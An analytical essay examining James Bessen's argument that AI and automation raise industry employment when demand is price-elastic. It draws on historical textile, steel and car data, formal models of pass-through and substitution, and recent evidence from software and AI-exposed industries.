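# Whether AI cuts or raises employment: James Bessen's argument from product demand

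## Bessen's argument and the history of cloth, steel and cars

Economists have disagreed since the Industrial Revolution about whether labor-saving technology reduces the number of jobs. In 1819 David Ricardo told the British Parliament that machines "did not lessen the demand for labor", a line that Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) quote as an early and influential statement of the optimistic view. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the dispute. If AI lets one worker do the work of two, an industry can make what it made before with half the workers. But it can also cut its price and sell more, and if sales more than double, it will need more workers than before.

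James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law, argued in the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) that automation adds jobs in an industry as long as buyers respond strongly to lower prices, and removes jobs once they stop doing so. He wrote the chapter for a September 2017 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of economists. A working paper version, *AI and Jobs*, came out in January 2018, and the book in May 2019. Most of the statistical work behind the chapter is in a longer article, *Automation and Jobs* (2019), in the journal *Economic Policy*. The *Financial Times* discussed the longer article in 2026, according to Boston University's *Will AI bring a “jobpocalypse”?* (2026).

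Bessen's argument depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 percent. Demand is elastic when ε is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. For example, if a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity bought by 2 percent, ε is 2 and demand is elastic.

### The condition for job growth

Bessen's model describes an industry that makes cloth with labor alone. Write L for the amount of labor, A for labor productivity (output per worker or per hour) and q for output. Then

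q = A · L

Competition pushes the price of a yard down to the cost of the labor in it. If the wage is w and a worker makes A yards, that cost is

p = w / A

At this price buyers want a quantity D(p), and the mills make exactly that much, so D(p) = A · L. Rearranging gives the number of workers:

L = D(p) / A

If productivity rises by 1 percent and the wage stays the same, the price falls by 1 percent, so sales, the top of the fraction, grow by ε percent. Each yard takes 1 percent less labor, so employment changes by about ε − 1 percent, or in calculus notation, d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1. Employment grows if demand is elastic and shrinks if it is inelastic.

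The same reasoning applies when one worker can do the work of two. Suppose an industry's 100 workers make 1,000 units that sell for $10 each, then productivity doubles and the price falls to $5. With a constant elasticity of 2, sales quadruple to 4,000 units, and at 20 units per worker the industry needs 200 workers. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, sales rise only to about 1,414 units, and the industry needs about 71 workers.

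In Bessen's model, the elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls, and the speed of improvement determines only the size of the change. When demand is elastic, faster progress therefore makes employment grow faster, although people often suppose that AI threatens jobs because it improves so quickly. The model assumes that buyers receive the whole cost saving and that people still do part of the work, since extra sales would need no extra workers under complete automation.

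### Rising and falling employment in three industries

Some American manufacturing industries have both gained and lost large numbers of jobs. In 1958 the mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry employed more than 500,000. By 2011 the mills had 16,000 and the steel industry 100,000. But for a century or more before the decline, employment in both industries had grown as productivity rose. Productivity in cotton rose 3 percent a year from 1820 to 1900, while the mills were hiring, and 2.9 percent a year over the full period from 1820 to 1995. Employment in motor vehicles rose and fell in a similar way, peaking nearly a century after employment in textiles. Economists call this pattern an inverted U.

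Since productivity in cloth grew at much the same pace in the good decades and the bad ones, something else must have changed. Bessen's candidate is the elasticity of demand. Early on, cheaper cloth met needs that people had gone without, and later most uses for cloth were already served. He put numbers on the change, which he called "very rough estimates":

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Years of data | Productivity growth per year | R-squared |
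|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 1820–1995 | 2.9% | 0.993 |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 1860–1982 | 2.4% | 0.982 |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1910–2007 | 1.4% | 0.984 |

*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017), a full draft of the longer article, sets out the method. Bessen measured output in physical units (yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, numbers of cars and trucks), added net imports and divided by the population to get consumption per head. He then fitted an S-shaped curve relating consumption per head to labor productivity, choosing the coefficients that minimized the squared errors. His elasticity is the slope of that curve on logarithmic scales. R-squared is the share of the variation in consumption that the curve accounts for, and 0.98 or more is a very close fit.

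Some of the individual figures are less reliable than the fit suggests. The cotton data begin in 1820, so the 1810 elasticity comes from extrapolating the curve back. Bessen had no suitable price series for cars, so the "price" elasticity of 6.77 measures the response to productivity and assumes that prices fell in step. He could check that assumption for the other two products, using the wholesale prices of cotton sheeting and steel rails. Productivity tracked the ratio of wages to prices closely in cotton (a correlation of 0.98) and a little less closely in steel (0.88), where energy and material costs jumped after 1974.

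### Rival explanations

Other economists had explained the decline of manufacturing employment before Bessen. His complaint is that their explanations do not account for the earlier rise.

William Baumol argued in 1967 that manufacturing loses its share of jobs because its productivity grows faster than that of services. Bessen replies that in the nineteenth century productivity grew 3 percent a year in cotton and steel, against 2.3 to 2.6 percent in American corn, oats and wheat, yet the share of workers in farming fell while mills and steelworks hired. Baumol's result holds only under certain conditions, usually that buyers do not shift heavily toward whatever becomes cheaper. Bessen is in effect saying that this condition failed in the early decades and held in the later ones, so the two accounts are closer than they look. In a summary of his article for the economics site VoxEU, Bessen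 made a similar reply to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had argued that rapid productivity growth raises the demand for labor and mediocre growth lowers it. He pointed out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in both periods.

An older tradition explains demand by income. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when incomes rise by 1 percent. Ernst Engel in 1857 and Colin Clark in 1940 held that it is below 1 for necessities such as food and clothing, so societies spend a smaller share of their money on them as they grow richer. This fits the late twentieth century fairly well. But in the nineteenth century, Americans' purchases of cotton cloth grew fast as their incomes rose. That would make cloth a luxury then and a necessity later, and the theory does not explain the change.

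Kiminori Matsuyama's 2002 model does allow for a switch. In it, people satisfy their wants in order, filling up on one product and moving to the next as their incomes rise. That yields an inverted U for each industry and roughly the right sequence of industries. Bessen's first objection is that consumption took off after inventions: cloth after the power loom reached American mills in 1814, steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. There is no obvious reason why earlier markets should have filled up just then. His second objection is that income grew much less than productivity. Between 1810 and 2011 real income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight-hundredfold and the real price of cloth fell about a thousandfold. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for price, because productivity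 rose nearly thirtyfold before 1900 and by about the same factor afterward, when cheaper cloth was no longer adding many sales. I would not dismiss the income explanation on those numbers, and the timing seems the better argument.

### Prices, incomes and population

The close fit is weaker evidence for the role of prices than it seems. Consumption and productivity both rose for a century or more, and a flexible curve will link almost any two series that do so. To check whether surges in demand had distorted his results, Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year and its square in a simpler version of the regression. The predictions based on the year and those based on productivity had a correlation of 0.97 for cotton, 0.99 for steel and 0.75 for cars. He found this reassuring, but it also means that for cloth and steel the date predicts consumption about as well as productivity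 does, and incomes, towns and railroads were growing over the same years.

The effect of income on demand is especially hard to separate from the effect of price. In the model, productivity equals the wage divided by the price, which is the number of yards that an hour's pay will buy. That number rises when cloth gets cheaper, and it rises just as much when wages go up. Bessen's main estimates treat the two as equivalent. He then estimated a separate effect for income, using a coefficient α that makes the income elasticity (1 − α)ε. If α is 0, income matters as much as price, and if α is 1, income does not matter. For cotton, his estimate of α was −0.06 with a standard error of 0.58, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.1 and includes both 0 and 1. The estimates for steel (0.26, standard error 0.22) and cars (−0.80, standard error 0.68) rule out an α of 1, which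 suggests that rising incomes helped to sell both. If AI makes a service cheaper while its customers earn no more than before, only the price part of the historical response carries over.

Bessen reports that cotton productivity rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, but he does not say whether he means total consumption or consumption per person. He probably means consumption per person, because his fitted curve gives about 1 yard per person in 1810 and about 75 yards in 1900. The US population grew roughly tenfold between those years, so total consumption must have risen roughly 700 to 1,000 times.

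On those figures, consumption per head outgrew productivity by a factor of about three, so mill employment would have roughly tripled with a constant population. Population growth multiplied that by ten. The curve also implies that the elasticity had fallen to 1 by the time productivity reached about nine times its 1810 level, or roughly a third of its 1900 level. Counting back from 1900 at 3 percent growth a year, that happened in the 1860s. Mill employment kept growing for decades afterward. For much of the rise, then, cotton jobs grew because there were more Americans to clothe, even though demand per person was already inelastic. Bessen's employment predictions include population, so this isn't an error in his model, but it weakens the simple lesson that elastic demand created the jobs.

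Bessen notes in a companion paper, *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, that the historian Robert Zevin had already named the growing population of the West as the main cause of the early boom. Zevin also guessed that the elasticity began at about 2.5, close to Bessen's 2.13.

Some of the new demand for cotton probably replaced other cloth. According to *The American Textile Industry in the Nineteenth Century*, household manufacture met most American families' needs at the time of the Revolution, and imports supplied the finer fabrics. Bessen's series includes homemade cotton cloth, so the switch from homemade to mill cotton does not inflate it. He counts 9.6 million yards of homemade cotton in 1820, about a yard a person, and finds little after 1830. But the series leaves out the wool and linen that households also made. If a family stopped weaving linen and bought cotton instead, its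 purchases count as new demand even if it wore no more cloth than before. Bessen does not estimate how common this was.

Imports affected jobs more than they affected consumption. The consumption series includes net imports, so when a customer switched from British to American cloth, American mills gained work but the consumption figures stayed the same. *Path Dependence and the Origins of Cotton Textile Manufacturing in New England* (Rosenbloom, 2002) traces the start of the industry's expansion to the Embargo Act of 1807 and the War of 1812, which kept British goods out.

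Trade mattered again during the decline. Bessen estimates that productivity growth without enough extra demand explains 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80 percent of those lost in steel. After 1995, the textile figure drops to 35 percent. By then, imported clothing made from foreign cloth had taken much of the market from the American clothing makers that bought from the mills. His elasticity estimates stop in 1995 for cotton and 1982 for steel because his measure of consumption misses cloth and steel imported inside finished goods.

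### From three industries to others

Cloth, steel and cars all became very large industries. An industry that faced inelastic demand from the start would have shed workers as soon as it mechanized, and nobody would now study it as a leading industry. Bessen concedes in the companion paper that the "leading industries" were by definition the ones that grew rapidly. In farming, by contrast, productivity grew nearly as fast as in the mills, but the share of employment fell. The three histories show that automation and job growth can go together for a long time, but not how often this happens.

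Bessen tested his argument more broadly on data from 227 American industries between 1984 and 2007. He expected computers to do more harm to employment in manufacturing than elsewhere, because two centuries of falling prices should have left demand for manufactured goods less elastic than demand for other things. In his basic regression, average computer use was associated with employment growth about 3 percentage points a year slower in manufacturing and about 1 point faster in other industries, although the second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he controlled for fixed differences between industries, both estimates were negative, and the effect was still worse in manufacturing. Another method, meant to account for the possibility that growing industries buy more computers, showed a clear gain outside manufacturing and no effect within it. The gap between the two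 sectors is therefore fairly consistent, but the gain outside manufacturing depends on the method. Bessen did not measure the elasticity of demand in any of these industries.

Even when an industry's employment grows, the people whose work the machines took over can suffer heavy losses. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the real wages of British handloom weavers fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Bessen expects AI to eliminate jobs in some occupations and create them in others, and he regards workers' moves between occupations as the main difficulty for policy.

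Bessen's argument depends on people keeping some part of the work. As evidence that they usually do, he followed the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 census up to 2010. Most still existed in some form. Some, such as boardinghouse keepers, had disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service, and telegraph operators had disappeared because their technology became obsolete. He attributed only the loss of elevator operators largely to automation. The count indicates how rarely machines took over every task in an occupation, but it is a poor measure of job losses, since an occupation can survive with very few people in it. The cloth mills, for example, lost about 95 percent of their production workers after 1958.

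Bessen also points to legal work, a case closer to AI. Lawyers now use software to search the documents in a lawsuit, which had taken up much of paralegals' time, yet the number of paralegals grew as the market for the software boomed. Elastic demand could explain this growth if cheaper searches led lawyers to order many more of them. But Bessen gives no figures for the searches, and paralegal employment might have grown for other reasons. He expected automation to remain mostly partial for another ten or twenty years because the AI of the time failed badly at many tasks that people can do.

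## Why job growth reverses, and when elastic demand is not enough

Demand for cloth, steel and cars went from elastic to inelastic as the products got cheaper. Bessen explains the change with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people put a product to many uses and value some uses far more than others. When stone gets cheaper, builders who already use it save money, and other buyers start using it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Similarly, a buyer will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth for draperies only if the price is modest. Each price cut adds uses that buyers value less, until few new uses remain.

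### Demand as a spread of uses

Suppose people buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. Let F(p) be the share of all possible uses, measured in yards, that are worth less than p, and let f(p) be the density of uses at that value. If the yards needed for every possible use add up to 1, demand is

D(p) = 1 − F(p)

A 1 percent price cut adds new uses amounting to about 0.01 · p · f(p). Dividing by the uses that buyers already had gives the percentage rise in sales, so at a fixed wage the elasticity is

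ε = p · f(p) / (1 − F(p))

A price cut increases demand by a large percentage when the price is high, because people buy the product for only a few uses and a handful of new ones is a large gain. Once the price is low, people already buy it for most of its uses, so the same cut adds little.

Bessen proves that for four common distributions of values (normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform), there is a price above which demand is elastic and below which it is inelastic. If an industry's price starts above that level and later falls below it, employment in the industry follows an inverted U, first rising and then falling.

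The eventual decline does not depend on the choice of distribution. Demand can never exceed 1, so employment, which is D(p)/A, can never exceed 1/A, which shrinks toward zero as productivity grows. Bessen in effect assumes saturation by giving each product a fixed list of uses, though he acknowledges that new technology may add to the list. He also assumes that close substitutes do not get much cheaper at the same time. That may be a poor assumption for AI, which could cut the cost of several competing services at once, so that each gains fewer customers from the others.

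If the distribution is exponential with parameter λ = 1 and the wage is 1, then demand at price p is e^(−p), the elasticity of demand equals p, and employment is L = p · e^(−p).

| Price | Productivity | Share of uses served | ε | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 4 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 2 | 0.271 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.607 | 0.5 | 0.303 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.779 | 0.25 | 0.195 |

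Employment peaks when buyers have filled only 37 percent of their possible uses, or 50 percent with a uniform distribution. A large unmet need therefore does not guarantee further job growth.

### Fast and slow progress

In this example, Bessen's claim that faster progress speeds up job growth when demand is elastic holds for small productivity gains. At a price of 2 the elasticity is 2, so a 1 percent gain in productivity adds about 1 percent to employment. But a large price drop, from 2 to 0.25, cuts employment from 0.271 to 0.195, a loss of 28 percent, even though demand was elastic at first. Employment falls below its original level once productivity has risen nearly fivefold, and a price drop this large requires an eightfold rise.

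The speed of productivity growth also determines how long employment rises. If productivity grows 3 percent a year, about the pace in cotton, the elasticity of demand takes 70 years to fall from 2 to 0.25, and employment rises for the first 23. At 30 percent a year, jobs grow faster at first, as Bessen's argument implies, but employment peaks in less than three years and the whole fall in elasticity takes eight. Population growth, which kept the cotton mills hiring after demand per person became inelastic, would also help much less, since a population grows very little in eight years.

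### Pass-through and labor's share of costs

So far we have assumed that a 1 percent gain in productivity lowers the price by 1 percent, but firms may keep some of the saving. Let φ stand for pass-through, the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. For each 1 percent gain in productivity, sales then grow by φ · ε percent and employment changes by φ · ε − 1 percent, so jobs grow only if φ · ε is above 1. If buyers get half the saving, ε must exceed 2 for jobs to grow. If they get none, employment falls by about 1 percent for each 1 percent gain in productivity, however elastic demand is.

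Market power does not by itself reduce pass-through. Angrist (2024), in the MIT lecture notes *Labor Demand*, gives the condition for a monopolist's hiring. With a constant demand elasticity of 2, it implies a price of twice the labor cost, so halving the cost halves the price. Employment then responds in the same proportion as under competition, though from a lower level. In the exponential example, a monopolist instead adds a fixed amount of 1 to its cost, so when the cost falls from 1 to 0.5, the price falls by only 25 percent, from 2 to 1.5.

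Labor is also rarely a firm's only cost. Angrist gives the standard formula for this case, which economists call the fundamental law of factor demand. Let s be labor's share of cost and σ the elasticity of substitution between labor and other inputs. If the wage falls by 1 percent, firms use labor in place of other inputs, which adds (1 − s) · σ percent to the labor they hire. They also cut prices by s percent and sell more, which adds another s · ε percent.

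A 1 percent gain in labor productivity has the same effect on the cost of a given amount of work as a 1 percent wage cut. But each worker now does 1 percent more, so employment changes by

s · ε + (1 − s) · σ − 1 percent

When labor is the only cost, s is 1 and the formula reduces to Bessen's ε − 1. When labor is 40 percent of cost and firms cannot substitute at all (s = 0.4, σ = 0), ε must exceed 2.5 for employment to grow, because a 1 percent productivity gain lowers the price by only 0.4 percent.

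Some substitution makes the condition easier to meet, because firms shift work from machines and other inputs to workers who have become more productive. Hamermesh's *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, a survey written decades before generative AI, puts the substitution part of the formula between 0.15 and 0.5. If labor is 40 percent of cost, ε must then exceed a threshold somewhere between 1.25 and 2.1. In cotton, the ratio of wages to prices closely tracked labor productivity, which suggests that the mills' other costs per yard fell along with labor costs. But AI might save labor in an industry without making its buildings, materials or equipment any cheaper.

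### AI as a separate input

A firm may also buy AI as a separate input, such as a software subscription, that gets cheaper over time. If labor and AI are the only two costs, Angrist's formulas imply that a 1 percent fall in the price of AI changes employment by (1 − s) · (ε − σ) percent. Cheaper AI then adds jobs only if ε exceeds σ. Easier substitution hurts employment in this case, whereas it helped when the technology made the workers themselves more productive. A forecast therefore depends on whether AI acts as a separate input or makes workers more productive, which can't be determined from the elasticity of demand.

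Steele and Cruz (2026) give examples of high and low σ in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. Live translation software can replace an interpreter at a public event, so σ is above 1. An anesthesiologist needs monitoring equipment, but the equipment cannot replace the anesthesiologist, so σ is below 1. They also describe a firm that produces reports with software and analysts' time, weighted equally.

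Suppose that a unit of software and an hour of analyst time cost the same at first, and that ε is 2. The price of software then halves, and the firm chooses the cheapest mix of the two. With σ at 0.5, analyst time per report falls by 15 percent, the price of a report falls by 27 percent, and analysts' total hours rise by 61 percent. With σ at 5 and ε still at 2, analyst time per report falls by 93 percent, so total hours fall by 80 percent even though sales nearly triple.

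Steele and Cruz conclude that cheaper technology expands an occupation when demand is elastic and substitution is difficult. Those conditions are sufficient, but demand doesn't have to be elastic. For example, cheaper AI still adds jobs when the elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.8 and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5.

The value of σ for AI is uncertain. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) suggests that AI may be closer to a complement than a substitute in some occupations. It cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 percent on average and helped less experienced workers most. But estimating σ requires data on how firms change their mix of people and AI when the relative price changes, which a productivity gain does not provide.

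These formulas assume that wages and the prices of other inputs stay fixed, and that returns to scale are constant, which means that doubling every input doubles output. If a growing industry has to raise wages to attract workers, its price falls less and it adds fewer jobs. If many industries shed workers together, wages may fall, which would preserve some jobs at lower pay.

### Complete automation and Bessen's time limit

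Bessen accepts that demand no longer protects jobs once machines do all the work of an occupation. He thought this might soon happen to some drivers and warehouse workers.

If the elasticity of demand stays constant, automating nearly all of the tasks can have a very different effect on employment from automating all of them. Suppose AI does a growing share of the tasks at negligible cost, and the price falls in line with the remaining labor. With a constant elasticity of 2, employment doubles when AI does half the tasks, grows tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent, then drops to zero at 100 percent. Few real markets could absorb a hundredfold rise in employment. Saturation can remove many of the jobs before automation is complete. In the exponential example, with a starting price of 4, employment peaks when AI does 75 percent of the tasks and falls to about half its starting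 level at 99 percent.

Bessen limited his 2019 analysis to the next ten or twenty years, because by then markets might become saturated and AI might be able to replace people completely in many more occupations. Both depend on how far prices fall and how capable AI becomes, so faster progress shortens the period his analysis covers.

Bessen expected the elasticity of demand to decline only modestly while AI served the same markets as earlier software. But he wrote that rapid cost cuts in services such as finance and health would make demand there less elastic. Entirely new products could add jobs that nobody has foreseen, and he noted that past predictions of technological unemployment had regularly missed such jobs.

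### Competition for the new jobs

Even when lower prices create new positions, AI may fill them. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labor market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems apply for the same positions as people but cost 70 percent of the human wage. People find openings slowly, while each AI system without a position applies to five firms every period. Firms add positions when the expected extra revenue justifies the cost, and they dismiss people when an AI system would save enough to cover the cost of firing. Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI and 30 times without.

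| ε | Rise in unemployment rate (percentage points) | Fewer people employed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The result for an ε of 8 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When firms could not add positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points, so firms' growth prevented most of that rise. This supports Bessen's emphasis on demand. But all four elasticities in the table are above 1, and in his model employment would have risen at each of them.

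The simulation also shows why small savings can be worse for workers than large ones. With ε at 2, unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points when AI cost as much as people, more than twice the rise when it cost 30 percent less. Firms had little reason to expand, and AI still filled many of the openings. Limiting each AI system to one application per period hardly changed this result.

The elasticities in the table describe demand for a single firm's output, so they are not comparable with Bessen's estimates for whole industries. Demand for one firm's output is usually more elastic because customers can switch to another firm. In Fofanah's model, firms also do not lose customers when their rivals expand, which probably overstates how much they can all grow together. The model fixes wages and uses stylized parameters, so the percentages are not forecasts.

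### Lost wages and total spending

Bessen's model treats cloth as a small part of the economy, so a weaver's lost wages have no noticeable effect on cloth sales. If AI displaces workers in many industries at once, that assumption fails. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas asks who will buy the extra output if AI does most of the work and wages shrink to a small share of income.

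Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model this worry with competing firms. In one example, a worker earns 1 and AI does the same job for 0.30. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. Replacing a worker therefore saves the firm 0.70 and costs the sector 0.35 in sales. With seven equal firms, the firm that automates bears only a seventh of those lost sales, or 0.05. Their formulas then imply that each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although the firms' joint profits would be highest at 35 percent. The extra automation lowers both workers' income and the firms' profits.

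The model leaves out the response that Bessen relies on, because spending on the sector depends on workers' incomes and outside demand but not on the price. When AI raises output in the model, the price falls in proportion and total revenue does not change. For a given income, this amounts to assuming a price elasticity of demand of exactly 1.

This assumption is too pessimistic for an industry with elastic demand, but it is more reasonable for the economy as a whole. When demand for a product is elastic, people spend more on it as its price falls. If their income stays the same, they must then spend less on other things or save less, so industries cannot all gain this way at once. For AI that affects most industries, the effect on jobs depends on whether total spending keeps up with what the economy can produce.

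The money that firms save on wages may go to customers through lower prices, or to owners or other workers as income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that spending by owners narrows the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly, but closes it only if owners spend all their profits in the sector. In the example above, if owners spend half, each firm still automates 61 percent of its tasks. The gap also closes if displaced workers find new jobs at their old pay. The authors doubt this will happen, citing the large and lasting losses of displaced workers in the past. They also acknowledge that layoffs have not yet reached the scale and speed at which the effect would be visible.

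Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, argue that the effect of AI depends on policy. In their model, workers spend all their income and the owners of capital save much of theirs, so a shift of income from wages to profits reduces spending. AI then causes a slump with high unemployment if policy does not respond, but a boom if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment. Investment drives the boom at first, and workers later consume more too, because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share of it.

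Estimates of the spending gap are still crude. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, assumes that each dollar of AI profits costs exposed workers 2.5 cents in income and brings other workers half a cent. Shareholders spend about 1.6 cents more, since most shares belong to rich households that spend little of any gain. Together the gains offset 86 percent of the loss. But plausible changes to either assumption about workers' incomes would turn the small net loss into a net gain.

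A central bank may also find full employment hard to maintain. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation initially reduces firms' demand for labor, so real wages must fall to keep everyone employed. Because employers rarely cut money wages, real wages fall through higher prices, and the bank has to accept more inflation. Later, workers may spend so little that full employment would require an interest rate below zero, which the bank cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor, which make workers cheaper to hire while supporting their incomes.

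## Output and demand where AI is already used

Employment can rise or fall for many reasons, so testing Bessen's argument also requires data on how much an industry sells and, ideally, what it charges. Researchers now have output data for software, legal services and American industries in general, but good price data are much scarcer.

### Software

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counted 2.5 million American software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He calculated that the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew about 9.3 percent a year.

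If output grows 9.3 percent a year and output per developer grows 6.0 percent, the number of developers grows about 3.1 percent a year (1.093 / 1.060 − 1). Bessen concludes that demand for software is elastic enough to outweigh the labor that AI saves.

A stricter test is whether output grew faster when productivity did. Bessen gives a single growth rate for output, 9.3 percent a year, and does not specify the years. If that rate held both before and after 2022, faster productivity growth slowed the growth in developer jobs from 5.2 to 3.1 percent a year. His headcount, however, implies that demand did speed up. The number of developers rose from 2.1 to 2.5 million in 39 months, or about 5.5 percent a year, and with productivity growing 6.0 percent a year, output would have had to grow nearly 12 percent a year.

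In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) studied all occupations that involve a lot of programming, a wider group than software developers. They found that employment in these occupations has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared, but much more slowly than before. Slow growth in the industries that employ coders does not explain the change.

Part of the difference may come from job titles. The number of full-time "computer programmers" fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 352,000 in 2025, according to the *Employed full time* series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Bessen notes that this title has been in decline for decades, and some people who used to hold it may now be counted as developers.

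Recent evidence on hiring of software developers is mixed. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that American job postings for developers had risen almost 15 percent since February 2025, while postings overall had fallen 7 percent. Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase in the year to May 2026. But in November 2026, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* reported that demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled.

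Fast output growth also does not reveal the price elasticity of demand. People buy more software when it gets cheaper, but also when their incomes rise, when someone invents a new use for it, and when its quality improves. Let g be the percentage by which demand would have grown each year at an unchanged price, and suppose that prices fell as fast as productivity rose. Then

9.3 = g + 6.0 · ε

The elasticity of demand, ε, was 1.55 if demand would not otherwise have grown (g = 0), 1 if it would have grown 3.3 percent a year anyway, and 0.5 if it would have grown 6.3 percent. Employment grows equally fast in all three cases, so Bessen's figures are compatible with both elastic and inelastic demand. But if ε is 0.5, a sudden jump in productivity would cut jobs.

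Bessen uses "elastic" more broadly here than in his 2019 model. He counts better quality and new products, as well as lower prices, as part of the response to AI. That is reasonable where AI causes the improvements, but inventions unrelated to AI and rising incomes would have increased sales anyway.

Bessen also notes that output per developer rose 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 while jobs multiplied, and he finds it hard to see why a further 50 percent gain from AI would not add jobs too. However, the earlier gain took 22 years, which gave incomes and new uses time to grow. A 50 percent gain within two or three years would leave them much less time.

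In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) put more weight on the limits of automation. They divide an engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a result that someone has checked and takes responsibility for. They argue that AI has greatly reduced the work of building but barely changed the other two parts. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases.

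The gain may have been so small because developers spend only part of their working day coding. Earlier surveys put that share at anywhere from 9 to 61 percent. If AI did all the coding instantly, a developer at the low end could do about 10 percent more work and one at the high end about 2.6 times as much. A 30 percent gain corresponds to saving 23 percent of a developer's time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also believe demand for software is highly elastic. As evidence, they note that the amount of software has grown a millionfold while programming jobs went from almost none in 1950 to millions. This history has the same problem as Bessen's growth rates. Their stronger point is that engineers are hard to replace. If productivity rises only 30 percent, output has to grow 30 percent to keep everyone employed, which is much easier than growing eightfold.

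It is less certain how long this will last. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better AI will not remove the need for people at either end, because once AI can make a decision well, that decision no longer gives a firm an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They argue that people must check the work partly because current AI is too unreliable to go unsupervised, which could change. They reply that laws and professional norms can still require a person to answer for the result. That would protect some jobs, but one person might be able to answer for far more software than today.

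Narayanan and Kapoor also consider whether other people will write the extra software, such as lawyers who build their own legal tools. Demand could then be very elastic without adding any jobs for engineers. They expect this not to happen, since people made similar predictions about the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL. Most software engineers already work outside the software industry. Total employment at software publishers rose only about 2 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to FRED's *Employment for Information*. Software that a bank writes for its own use has no market price, which makes the elasticity of demand even harder to measure.

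### Exposed industries and firms

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used records covering nearly all American employers to study output and jobs. They scored each industry in each state for AI exposure, based on the occupations it employed before the pandemic and on ratings of what AI can do in each occupation. The oil industry in Texas, for example, is more exposed than the one in Oklahoma because it relies more on programmers and marketers. They then compared how output and jobs changed across these industry-state pairs, after removing the effects of anything that affected a whole state or industry in a given year.

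Output rose 7 percent for each standard deviation of exposure to AI (roughly the typical distance from the average). Employment rose 4 percent where AI probably needs a human collaborator, but did not change significantly where AI can do the tasks alone. This fits Bessen's condition that extra sales add jobs only if people keep part of the work.

In *The Bottom Rung*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the two economists takes the result as a sign of elastic demand. But the study compares the same industry in different states. A firm in Texas can win customers from a firm in Oklahoma, so demand for one state's output is more elastic than demand for the whole country's. Some of the 4 percent may be jobs that moved between states.

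The timing is also a puzzle, because the effects begin in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. In an article for the website ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston explain that businesses already had AI tools such as GitHub Copilot for programming and Jasper for marketing copy. But even in fall 2023, only 3.7 percent of American firms used AI, according to a Census Bureau figure that Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) cite in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Large firms may have adopted AI earlier than others, but a 7 percent rise in output is a lot to attribute to technology with so few users.

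Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, which people could do from home during the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a study based on unemployment claims, reports that exposed jobs did relatively well in 2020 and 2021, which is consistent with remote work protecting them. Johnston and Makridis remove national trends in each industry, but this only partly solves the problem, because the same industry can employ a different mix of workers in each state. For example, the oil industry would have been disrupted less by the pandemic in a state where it had more office staff than in one where it had more drilling crews.

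The study also bears on pass-through. In the ProMarket article, Makridis and Johnston estimate that output had risen by roughly 10 percent by 2024 and total pay by 4.8 percent. Labor normally receives about 60 percent of output, so the extra pay equals 2.9 percent of output, or 29 percent of the gain. They conclude that firms kept the rest as profit. They describe this as a five-point fall in labor's share, but on these numbers the share falls from 60 to about 57 percent, a drop of about three points, or 5 percent.

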